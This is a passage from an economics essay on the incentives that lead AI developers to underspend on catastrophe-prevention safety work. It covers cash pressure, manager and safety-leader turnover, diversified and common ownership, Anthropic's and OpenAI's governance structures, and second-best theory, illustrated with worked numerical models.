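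The effective π is higher at a company that will soon have to sell new shares. Economists such as Michael Jensen have welcomed this pressure because it stops managers from wasting shareholders' money. The pressure can both shorten managers' horizons and reduce waste, and some of the safety projects they cut because of it may have been poor ones.

### Two ways for a company to fail

A company can fail because it earns too little or because it causes an accident it can't pay for. Spending on precautions makes an accident less likely but leaves the company with less money. In Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric's (2017) model, which Trout summarises, a company whose main danger is too little profit takes less care than is efficient, and even less than the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. If the main danger is an accident, the company may take more care than is efficient, because its owners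 would lose their future profits as well as their current assets.

In the running model, suppose each $1 billion of safety spending raises the chance that the developer runs out of money by 0.1 percentage points. The owners would lose a $500 billion company if that happened, so the risk adds an expected $0.5 billion to the cost of every $1 billion spent on safety. The developer then spends $1.2 billion on safety instead of $1.6 billion. If each $1 billion raised the chance by 0.8 percentage points, the developer would spend nothing on safety.

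If the catastrophe were smaller, a developer's owners could want to spend more on safety than society would want. If an accident did $200 billion of harm, society would want $0.7 billion of safety spending. But if the accident also bankrupted the developer and its $500 billion business passed to creditors, the owners would want to spend $1.6 billion.

Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, and they assume that precautions only reduce profits. That assumption fits work on preventing catastrophes better than work on making a chatbot reliable, which customers may pay for. They also acknowledge that a company betting on a major new product may behave less predictably, since it is likely to do either very well or very badly. Trout thinks their main conclusion still holds in that case.

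### What finance executives admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 finance executives, mostly at public companies. They asked what each executive's company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it looked likely to miss its earnings target. About 80 percent said their company would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said it would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Among technology companies, the figures were 90 and 72 percent. At unprofitable companies, 71 percent said their company would delay a project, compared with 51 percent at profitable ones.

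The survey also described a project that would earn 16 percent at a company whose cost of capital was 12 percent. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent if the company would still meet analysts' forecast, and at 59 percent if the project would make it miss the forecast by ten cents a share.

Only about a tenth of the executives approached took part in the survey, and it didn't ask about safety. What executives said they would do may also differ from what they do, but Graham and colleagues suggest the true figures may be higher, because people seldom exaggerate their willingness to make bad decisions.

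### Injuries, air accidents and pollution

Companies under pressure to meet earnings forecasts seem to have more workplace injuries. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) combined company accounts with injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, covering 868 firms (MEC&F Expert Engineers, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, 2017). About one in 24 workers was injured each year at firms that just met or barely beat analysts' forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms (OHS Insider, *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*).

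The injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with cuts in the kind of spending that includes training and supervision. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) adds that the link was weaker where injuries cost the company more, such as in states with more expensive workers' compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. This suggests that managers neglect safety less when they can see what accidents cost.

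Attention from the stock market can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms with more analyst coverage had fewer injuries, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. So analysts may make a company safer in general, even though their forecasts make it less safe in quarters when it is close to missing them.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied how profits affected safety at 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was 7.4 percent lower, or about 3.2 accidents per million departures instead of 3.4. The estimate is imprecise. But Rose found a larger effect when comparing each airline with itself over time, so the link is probably not just due to good managers making some airlines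 both more profitable and safer. The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest, perhaps because regulators watched them more closely.

Peter Madsen's later study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 complicates this. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target, and less likely when profits were much higher or much lower. This fits Caskey and Ozel's results, because a small cut in safety spending can lift a company to its target only if the company is already close.

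Lack of cash seems to have a separate effect. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that US firms had more spills when their cash flow fell. In two natural experiments, they also found that spills rose after outside events left firms with less money and fell after outside events left them with more. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 US firms that went bankrupt. The rate at which they released water pollution above their legal limits rose by 50 percent as bankruptcy approached, then returned to its earlier level after they filed.

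Of these studies, Cohn and Deryugina's gives the best evidence of cause and effect. All of them concern familiar accidents and pollution, which companies and regulators can count. Cuts to work on rare AI catastrophes would be harder to notice, so developers may be more tempted to make those cuts.

### Which developers need money soon

OpenAI needs a lot more money soon. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) gives a lower, adjusted figure for the third quarter, which still exceeds OpenAI's revenue of roughly $10 billion.

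OpenAI has also had trouble raising money. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September the company set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion and was still struggling to reach it in early December. Investors complained about how quickly it was spending and how little they could see of its finances. OpenAI had recently put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company may not be able to raise money on the stock market until 2027.

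By Evans and Gilpatric's reasoning, OpenAI is the leading developer most likely to cut back on safety, but cutting its safety budget would hardly help its finances. The $1.6 billion safety budget that is best for the developer in the running model would cover only 13 days of OpenAI's cash burn in 2026. Delays are a bigger financial problem. If a safety delay meant that OpenAI took a month longer to stop losing money, it would need almost $4 billion more at this year's average rate. A postponed launch could also make investors less willing to fund the company. So a shortage of money probably affects release dates and testing time more than the number of safety researchers.

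Anthropic, by contrast, had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The $80 billion loss in its accounts came from a rise in the company's value, which increased the recorded cost of notes that investors could exchange for shares. With the cash from its listing, Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money soon, so a disastrous accident may be the greater threat to its survival, which should make it more careful.

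But Anthropic now has to report its earnings every quarter, and it is close to the obvious target of breaking even. Its operating loss in the third quarter was only about 3 percent of its revenue, so a modest cut in spending could have produced a profit. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries in this kind of situation. OpenAI is so far from breaking even that no cut to its safety work would change what investors think of its earnings.

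Going public may matter less than this suggests. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, executives at private companies were about as willing as those at public ones to cut spending or delay projects to meet a target. Private companies also have investors and lenders to satisfy, as OpenAI did that autumn.

Google and the other large companies that fund AI from their own profits don't need to please new investors before each large project. They would be the most patient developers if running out of money were the only source of short horizons, but they also have quarterly forecasts to meet.

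### Frequent releases and changing safety leaders

Developers also work to short product cycles. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, and by late October 2026 it had also released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. At one release every three months, a three-year research project would span twelve releases. A team whose success depends on the next release would prefer a filter that is ready in six weeks to a project that long. However, a safety improvement that misses one release can go into the next without a long wait.

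The chief executives have kept their jobs for much longer than the products have lasted. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since it was founded in 2021. Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023 after its board removed him.

Heads of safety have changed more often, especially at OpenAI. John Schulman took over the company's alignment research when Jan Leike left in May 2024, then left for Anthropic that August. Aleksander Madry led the Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, for about nine months before OpenAI moved him to other work in July 2024. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026. These are shorter stays and departures that made the news, so they don't give a fair average; Leike, for example, had led alignment research at OpenAI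 for more than three years.

Chief executives usually decide how much to spend on safety, while safety leaders have more say in how to spend it. If safety leaders expect to leave within a year or two, they have reason to choose projects that show results quickly, even when the total budget is right. Low safety spending can also cause turnover. Leike left after complaining that his team was short of computing power, so replacing him with someone more patient would not have solved the problem.

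### How far founders and investors look ahead

Founders tend to stay longer than hired managers. A founder with a 5 percent chance of leaving each year would barely approve the $1 billion programme. A founder who kept a large shareholding after leaving would also care about later losses, and one with voting control can't easily be dismissed for missing a forecast. Altman's brief removal shows that a long-serving chief executive can still lose the job suddenly, but the example of a manager who stays for four years is probably too pessimistic for the people who run today's leading AI companies.

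Investors have also been patient, funding OpenAI through years of losses because they expect large profits later. Jensen made the same point in the 1980s with the example of the biotechnology company Genentech. Stein replied that investors put little weight on a start-up's earnings because those earnings are a poor guide to its future, and that this changes as the company matures. A money manager told him a joke about analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic's earnings have nearly turned positive, so investors may soon give them more weight.

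Investors who ignore a start-up's losses still look for other signs of success, such as revenue growth or a popular new model. If investors use these signs to forecast profits, managers have a reason to boost them and neglect work that investors can't see. Investors' patience with losses is therefore weak evidence that they will tolerate safety delays, which slow growth.

A short horizon also matters less if a catastrophe could come soon. In the running model, suppose safety spending now would help prevent a catastrophe in a given year. Owners discount their $500 billion loss at 8 percent a year. A manager with a one-in-four chance of leaving each year counts the loss only if still at the company when it happens.

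| Years until the possible catastrophe | Best spending for owners ($ billion) | Best spending for the manager ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0 |

The manager's short horizon lowers safety spending by only $0.3 billion if the catastrophe might come next year, but the manager would spend almost nothing if it might come in four years. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan includes the expectation that AI will start improving itself soon. Leaders who expect this may think a catastrophe could happen while they are still in charge.

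Expecting a catastrophe soon does less to offset the pressure to raise money. A developer that has to close a funding round by the end of the quarter may put off safety work even if it thinks a catastrophe could happen within two years, because it might not last that long without the money.

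## Diversified investors and the harm one firm does to the rest

A developer with patient leaders and plenty of cash may still spend less on safety than its own shareholders would want. Most shareholders also own shares in other companies, often through a pension or an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list. If an AI catastrophe damaged those companies, the shareholders would lose money, but the developer's accounts would not include that loss.

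Hansen and Lott (1996) show in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers* that when companies affect each other's value, investors who own many of them want each company to maximise the value of their whole portfolio rather than its own value. Suppose a factory can save $10 million by dumping waste that costs a fishing company $15 million. Someone who owns only the factory gains from the dumping, but someone who owns 1 percent of both companies gains $100,000 and loses $150,000, so they would want the factory to stop.

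### Safety spending for an owner of the whole market

In the running model, suppose $5 trillion of the $10 trillion harm falls on listed companies, including $500 billion on the developer itself. An investor who owns a fraction f of every company pays that fraction of the safety bill and bears that fraction of the loss, so they want to minimize

f·s + f·p(s)·5,000

in billions of dollars. Because f multiplies both terms, it has no effect on the best level of spending. A billionaire and someone with a small pension would both choose ln(50), or about $3.9 billion. The developer would choose $1.6 billion for itself, so owners of the whole market would close about three-quarters of the $3 billion gap purely to protect their own wealth.

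Few investors own the same fraction of every company. If an investor owns a fraction a of the developer and b of every other listed company, the sum to minimize is

a·s + p(s)·(500a + 4,500b)

Dividing by a gives the usual expression, with

L = 500 + 4,500·b/a

| Investor | b/a | L ($ billion) | Best safety spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with no other investments | 0 | 500 | 1.6 |
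| Owns ten times as large a share of the developer as of other companies | 0.1 | 950 | 2.3 |
| Owns twice as large a share of the developer | 0.5 | 2,750 | 3.3 |
| Owns the same share of everything | 1 | 5,000 | 3.9 |
| Owns a quarter as large a share of the developer | 4 | 18,500 | 5.2 |

The last investor wants more safety spending than society would, because the developer's other owners would pay most of the bill.

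### From banks to the climate

After the 2008 financial crisis, John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon applied this reasoning to banks in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014). When a large bank fails, the damage spreads through the economy and lowers the value of its shareholders' other investments. Paying the bank's managers in its own shares doesn't help, because it ties their pay to the bank's value alone. Armour and Gordon proposed holding directors and executives personally liable for excessive risks. AI executives with large shareholdings in their own company have a similar incentive to ignore the rest of the market.

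Madison Condon's *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) applied the argument to climate change. Condon estimated that a large fund manager could gain more across its portfolio by making Exxon and Chevron cut their emissions than it would lose on its shares in the two companies.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) went further, arguing that companies should maximise their shareholders' welfare, which includes their moral concerns. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want a company they own to do the same. These concerns can include harm to people who own no shares. If an investor who owned the whole market also counted the other $5 trillion of harm at a fifth of its value, they would want $4.1 billion of safety spending.

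Companies may ignore such wishes even when most shareholders hold them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains why with an example from Hart and Zingales. A bidder offers a good price for a company and plans to make it more profitable but "dirty". A small shareholder's decision won't determine whether the bid succeeds, so they may sell even if they would prefer the company to stay clean. Boards that fear such a bid may adopt the dirty strategy first. A diversified investor could sell for the same reason and lose more on other investments than the bidder paid.

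American law doesn't require directors to consider their shareholders' other investments. In 2024 a court in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, dismissed a lawsuit in which a Meta shareholder, James McRitchie, argued that Meta's directors had maximised the company's value at the expense of its diversified shareholders. The court held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that one company. Directors of Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider the people their companies affect.

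### Whether large funds change what companies do

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the "Big Three" fund managers, own large stakes in most big American companies. In *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (2021), José Azar, Miguel Duro and colleagues found that the three mainly tried to influence large companies with high emissions, and that companies in which they owned more shares later emitted less. This link grew stronger as the managers made public commitments on climate change.

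This association doesn't prove that the fund managers caused the cuts, because governments and customers were pressing many of the same companies to cut emissions. The 2021 vote at Exxon is clearer evidence of the managers' power. Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02 percent of Exxon's shares, won three board seats with the managers' support. But the hedge fund argued largely that a change of strategy would make Exxon itself more valuable, so the vote doesn't show that the managers would sacrifice one company's profits to protect the others.

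Fund managers also have little to gain from such campaigns, as Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in 2019. A manager that charges 0.1 percent a year would earn only an extra $1 million a year if it raised its clients' wealth by $1 billion. Roberto Tallarita's *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) adds that a manager runs many funds and owes a duty to each. If a manager pressed AI developers to delay a release, clients in its index fund might gain while clients in its technology fund lost.

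The managers could also be sued if they agreed to slow AI development. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the Big Three, accusing them of using their stakes in coal companies to reduce output and raise prices.

### Who owns and controls the developers

Diversified investors already own much of the AI industry, but they control little of it.

| Developer | Main owners | Who controls the board |
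|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%), founders, staff and other investors | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; founders control the vote for the other three |
| OpenAI | Microsoft (27%) and OpenAI Foundation (26%) after the October 2025 restructuring | OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose shares trade publicly | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes |
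| Meta | Public shareholders and Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with about three-fifths of the votes |
| xAI | SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 | Elon Musk |

The figures for Amazon and Google come from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neither company can vote its shares. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.6 percent by converting all its notes into shares, though it has kept a limit on conversion. Nvidia and Google each agreed to buy $10 billion of non-voting shares when Anthropic listed, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026). At the listing price, each purchase was about 0.9 percent of the company. Microsoft bought shares in the same sale, so it owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI percentages come from *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), and later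 fundraising may have reduced them.

Ordinary savers are becoming owners of Anthropic too. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that index funds and American retirement plans could soon hold its shares. Anyone with an index fund that included Amazon and Alphabet already owned a small piece of Anthropic through those companies.

It is hard to predict how much safety spending a large corporate owner such as Amazon would want. Suppose a catastrophe at the developer in the running model would cost Amazon's other businesses $200 billion. With 14.6 percent of the shares, Amazon would bear all of that loss but only 14.6 cents of each dollar the developer spends on safety. In Amazon's calculation, the loss would therefore add about $1.4 trillion ($200 billion divided by 0.146) to L. Amazon would want the developer to spend $2.9 billion on safety, nearly twice what the developer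 would choose.

But Amazon also profits from Anthropic's growth. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Lichtenberg also reports that about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Microsoft earned $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in a single quarter, about 11 percent of its total, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. A long safety delay could reduce these investors' sales as well as the value of their shares.

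The founders' control of Anthropic doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. According to Anthropic's filing, a company set up by the seven cofounders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters but no right to profits. If Amazon sold its shares to index funds, the buyers would get votes, but the founders would still have a majority.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation

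The Long-Term Benefit Trust gives people with no financial stake in Anthropic control of most of its board. The trustees can therefore consider the full $10 trillion of harm without losing money themselves. The trust should have five trustees, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October 2026 they added Chris Stubbs, an astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

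It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the trustees would stop a profitable but dangerous release. The trust's governing agreement isn't public, as loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending such decisions to the board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

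It is also unclear who would hold careless trustees to account. *Amoral Drift* reports that, according to Anthropic's legal advisers, shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough can sue the trustees. The chapter expresses doubt that shareholders would sue over an unsafe but profitable strategy that trustees had allowed. Diversified shareholders could have a financial reason to sue, since the strategy might endanger their other investments, but they would need a large enough stake.

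The trust may become more powerful as the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left and their special voting share no longer exists, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms. That would make it harder for outside investors to replace them quickly, whether the investors wanted more safety spending or less.

At OpenAI, the non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. Its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker notes that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. To reduce this conflict of interest, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board.

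The foundation is far from a diversified investor. Its shares and rights to shares in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), while it gave away about $41 million that year. If it cared only about its wealth, it would want roughly the level of safety spending best for OpenAI, but its charitable mission gives it reason to want more.

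*Amoral Drift* argues that AI companies have guarded against pressure from the wrong people. Shareholders have few votes, but employees who own shares and suppliers with large investments can still push for profit. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and the board reinstated him. Employees with most of their wealth in one developer are much like the founder in the first row of the investor table.

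### How shareholders have voted on AI

Shareholders at several large companies have voted on AI proposals, mostly proposals for reports. In December 2023, about 21 percent of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal from Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Similar proposals won about 17 percent at both Alphabet and Meta in 2024. That year, proposals for companies to be more open about how they used AI won about 37 percent at Apple and 43 percent at Netflix.

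Founders' votes explain much of the difference. The Meta proposal won 17 percent of the vote. If Zuckerberg cast his three-fifths of the votes against it, more than two-fifths of the remaining votes were in favour. The proposal would then have failed even if every other shareholder had supported it. Anthropic's founders will have the same power, because their 50.1 percent also covers shareholder proposals.

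These votes are weak evidence that investors want more spending on preventing catastrophes. The proposals concerned misinformation and openness, and a report costs a company almost nothing compared with delaying a model. An investor might also want the report only to protect the value of that one company.

### When investors own several rivals

Common ownership, in which the same investors own competing companies, could make the race between developers less intense. Someone who owns equal shares of two rivals gains nothing when one takes profit from the other. If safety testing delays one company's product and its rival makes the sales instead, the investor loses only the cost of the testing.

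When one AI developer owns part of a rival, the effect is similar but smaller. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes large technology companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic as hedges on their own AI work. If a safety delay cost Google $400 million of profit and all of it went to Anthropic, Google would recover about $54 million through its 13.4 percent stake. It would still lose about $346 million, so it would have almost as much reason to hurry as it would without the stake.

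The same incentive can harm customers, because investors who own rival companies also gain when those companies stop undercutting each other's prices. Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) estimated that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 percent. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone later re-examined the data and found no such effect. The airline evidence is disputed, but investors who could persuade AI developers to race less could probably also persuade them to charge more.

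Workers may lose as well. *Common Ownership and Hedge Fund Activism* (Goshen and Levit, 2025) models diversified investors who support rules that make managers easier to remove. In the model, these rules give more power to activist hedge funds, which press companies to invest less and pay more to shareholders. Companies then hire fewer people, and wages fall across the economy. The diversified investors gain from the lower wages even if they didn't intend them. If activists treated safety research as another investment to cut, the same rules could reduce safety spending.

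### Harm that no portfolio records

The argument's largest weakness is that share prices don't reflect most of what people would lose in a catastrophe. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about a third in early 2020 but regained its previous peak that August. Investors who held the index throughout had recovered their losses by then, even though more than 150,000 Americans had died.

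If most of the $10 trillion of harm were deaths, listed companies might bear only $1 trillion of it. Owners of the whole market would then want $2.3 billion of safety spending instead of $3.9 billion. In *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, Magill, Quinzii and Rochet find that companies run for their shareholders spend too little on preventing risks to workers and consumers. They suggest telling companies to maximise the welfare of shareholders, workers and consumers. Diversification alone wouldn't achieve this, because workers and consumers would still bear losses that shareholders don't.

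The problem is much larger for extinction. If the world's shares were worth $160 trillion, that would be only 0.2 percent of the $80,000 trillion value of everyone's lives. Investors would die too, and may care about that far more than about their portfolios, but a fund manager who considers only financial returns would ignore their deaths.

Diversified investors may also gain more from AI than society does. Suppose a new model would raise the value of listed companies by $1 trillion, but $600 billion of this would come from paying workers less. If nobody else benefited, society would gain $400 billion. Investors who stood to lose $5 trillion in a catastrophe would accept an increase of up to 20 percentage points in its probability. Society, with $10 trillion to lose, would accept only 4 points. These investors would want the developer to spend more on safety than it does, but they would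 still support a release that left society worse off.

### Open global investment

Spreading ownership among more people is one way to make investors care about more of the harm. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in companies developing AGI, while the host country regulates those companies. He argues that this would spread the benefits more widely than a project run by one government and need less public money. Other countries might also feel less threatened by a foreign company if they owned part of it.

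Wider ownership could bring L closer to H. A government that bought shares for all its citizens could weigh their deaths and lost wages as well as the value of the shares. If such governments together represented everyone and could set the developer's policy, they would choose the socially optimal $4.6 billion. But ordinary shares wouldn't give them that power at a company like Anthropic, where the founders can outvote all other shareholders.

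Critics object that the plan would legitimise enormous fortunes for founders and early investors who, in their view, have made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that governments could tax the largest gains, and that a dangerous project would need the approval of both the company and its host government. Open investment could also speed up AI development by giving companies more money. Buying shares from other investors would avoid paying the company directly, but it would raise the share price, making it cheaper for the company to raise money later.

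## How the sources add up, reinforce and offset one another

An investor who owned every AI developer would have little reason to make them race, would gain when one used another's safety research, and would bear more of the harm from an accident. Common ownership would therefore affect several sources of the gap in safety spending at once. Estimating each source separately doesn't show their combined effect, because some multiply each other's effects, some offset each other, and some describe the same harm.

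### One calculation for several sources

Suppose five developers publish all their safety research, and without safety spending each has its own 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. If they spend S on safety research in total, each one's chance falls to 0.01·e^(−S). A developer loses $500 billion if it causes a catastrophe and nothing if a rival does. The total danger is five times that in the earlier example of shared research, where the 1 percent covered all five developers together.

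The first dollar of spending saves the developer that pays it $5, the five developers together $25, and society $500. As in the running model, the best level of spending is the natural logarithm of that saving:

| Who decides | Total safety spending ($ billion) | Chance of a catastrophe at any of the five | Expected harm to society ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | ln 500 = 6.2 | 0.01% | 1 |
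| The five developers, for their joint profit | ln 25 = 3.2 | 0.2% | 20 |
| Each developer alone | ln 5 = 1.6 | 1% | 100 |
| Managers who expect to leave | 0 | 5% | 500 |

The developers spend $4.6 billion less than society would want:

6.2 − 1.6 = 3.0 + 1.6

The $3.0 billion comes from harm that the developers don't bear, and the $1.6 billion comes from free-riding.

The last row adds the manager with a one-in-four chance of leaving each year. That manager valued a safety programme worth $1.44 billion to the owners at $0.27 billion, less than a fifth as much. If such managers ran all five developers and gave every expected loss that same weight, each would value the savings from the first dollar of safety spending at only 93 cents, so they would spend nothing.

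A short horizon would do much less damage by itself. If the managers counted the harm to everyone but still expected to leave, they would expect the first dollar spent on safety to save $93, and they would spend $4.5 billion. Spending falls to zero because the sources multiply. The first dollar saves society $500. Unborne harm divides that by 20, free-riding divides the result by 5, and the short horizon divides it again by more than 5, which leaves less than $1. Expected harm grows by similar factors as each source is added, from $1 billion to $20 billion, $100 billion and then $500 billion.

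When developers spend nothing on safety, removing one source of underspending may not change that. Suppose each dollar of safety spending also costs a developer a dollar in lost market position. The first dollar is worth only 46 cents to the manager for each dollar it costs. Ending the race would raise this to 93 cents, still too little to justify any spending. Replacing the managers with patient ones would raise it to $2.50, and the developers would spend $0.9 billion.

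### Why shares of the blame depend on the order

The missing spending can be split into $3.0 billion and $1.6 billion, but the extra harm can't be split so cleanly. Leaving aside the departing managers, expected harm is $99 billion above its best level. If the developers first stopped free-riding, expected harm would fall by $80 billion. If they first had to bear all the harm from their own accidents, it would fall by $95 billion, and ending free-riding would then remove only another $4 billion. Free-riding therefore accounts for between $4 billion and $80 billion of the extra harm, depending on which problem is solved first.

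The same thing happens in Gan's model of the race, in which three companies put 50 percent of their computing power into making AI more capable. They would put in 0.33 percent if there were no prize for speed, and 3.1 percent if each company counted all the danger from its own research. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap between the chance of catastrophe under racing and under a common rule. If the first change is instead to make each company count all the danger, it closes 61 percent. These shares total 152 percent, so they cannot be added to explain the gap.

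Undercounting danger and competing for the prize overlap as causes of low safety spending because each strengthens the other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same chance of winning.

### How the sources affect each other

Competition reduces safety spending more when a developer fears running out of money. In an earlier example, each $1 billion of safety spending added $0.5 billion of expected loss by raising the chance of failure, and the developer spent $1.2 billion. A dollar of lost profit raises that chance as much as a dollar of spending. If each $1 billion of safety work also loses $1 billion of profit to a rival, its full cost is $3 billion, and the developer spends only $0.5 billion.

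Trout adds that a start-up that falls behind may have to sell to owners who want faster growth, so a careful founder can't count on running a smaller, safer company. Fear of failure can also weaken the pressure to race if a company fears an accident more than low profits, but Trout thinks this is less likely.

Capped losses make a developer's payoff more convex. A 10 percent chance of a $500 billion accident means an expected harm to society of $50 billion, while a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion accident means $100 billion. A developer that can lose at most $500 billion has an expected loss of $50 billion from the first risk but only $5 billion from the second. It would therefore prefer the second, even though the expected harm to society is twice as large.

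Spillovers weaken the motive to win customers through safety. In an earlier example, a safety feature cost a firm $10 million, saved its customers $8 million and brought in $5 million of profit from rivals' customers. If rivals can copy the feature immediately, their customers have no reason to switch, and the firm loses at least $2 million by developing it. But if four rivals of the same size copied it for free, it would save customers $40 million in total, so the copying that removes the firm's reason to pay for the feature also makes the feature worth more than its $10 million cost.

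An investor who owns several developers has less reason to want them to race, and gains when one developer's safety research helps the others. Suppose again that each dollar of safety spending costs a developer a dollar in lost market position. Five separately owned developers would then spend $0.9 billion in total. An investor with an equal stake in all five would want them to spend $3.2 billion, because the investor would lose nothing when customers moved between them and would count the benefit of research to all five. If the investor also owned the rest of the stock market, and listed companies bore half the harm of each catastrophe, the investor would want $5.5 billion. The last two figures assume that the investor can tell the developers what to do, which few diversified investors can.

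### What a merger would change

A merger of all five developers would end both the race and the free-riding. It would also put more money at risk, because the merged company would be worth $2.5 trillion and could lose all of it in an accident caused by any one of its models. The company would spend $4.8 billion on safety, three times as much as the separate developers. If it kept each model in a subsidiary whose debts it didn't have to pay, each accident would still put only $500 billion at risk, and it would spend $3.2 billion.

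In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. But customers don't affect the companies' payoffs in that model, so it can't show what happens when customers have fewer alternatives.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* suggests that a merger would make products less reliable, although the paper covers competition among businesses that use an AI model, not among developers. By its formula, each business aims for 1.9 times the safety training that would maximize the industry's profit when five compete, but only 1.3 times when two do. A merger could therefore make a catastrophe less likely but ordinary errors more common. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose model covers only the catastrophe, find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances but not all.

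### The theory of the second best

Two problems can partly offset each other, so solving one can make matters worse. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster formalised this idea in 1956 as the theory of the second best, which holds that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy. Lipsey writes in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on its context.

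Suppose an AI service costs almost nothing to run, and 100 million people value it at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. Each user also causes $30 of expected harm to strangers. The table shows the service's combined value to users and providers, minus this harm.

| | One provider ($ billion) | Many competing providers ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Providers don't pay for the harm | 2.25 | 2.00 |
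| Providers pay for the harm | 1.84 | 2.45 |

A single provider that doesn't pay for the harm charges $50, and half the people buy the service. Competition would push the price to almost nothing, and everyone would use the service, including people who value it at less than the $30 of harm their use causes. If the single provider had to pay for the harm, it would raise its price to $65 and exclude even more people who value the service at more than $30. Adding competition alone or making the provider pay for the harm alone leaves society worse off, but doing both gives the best result.

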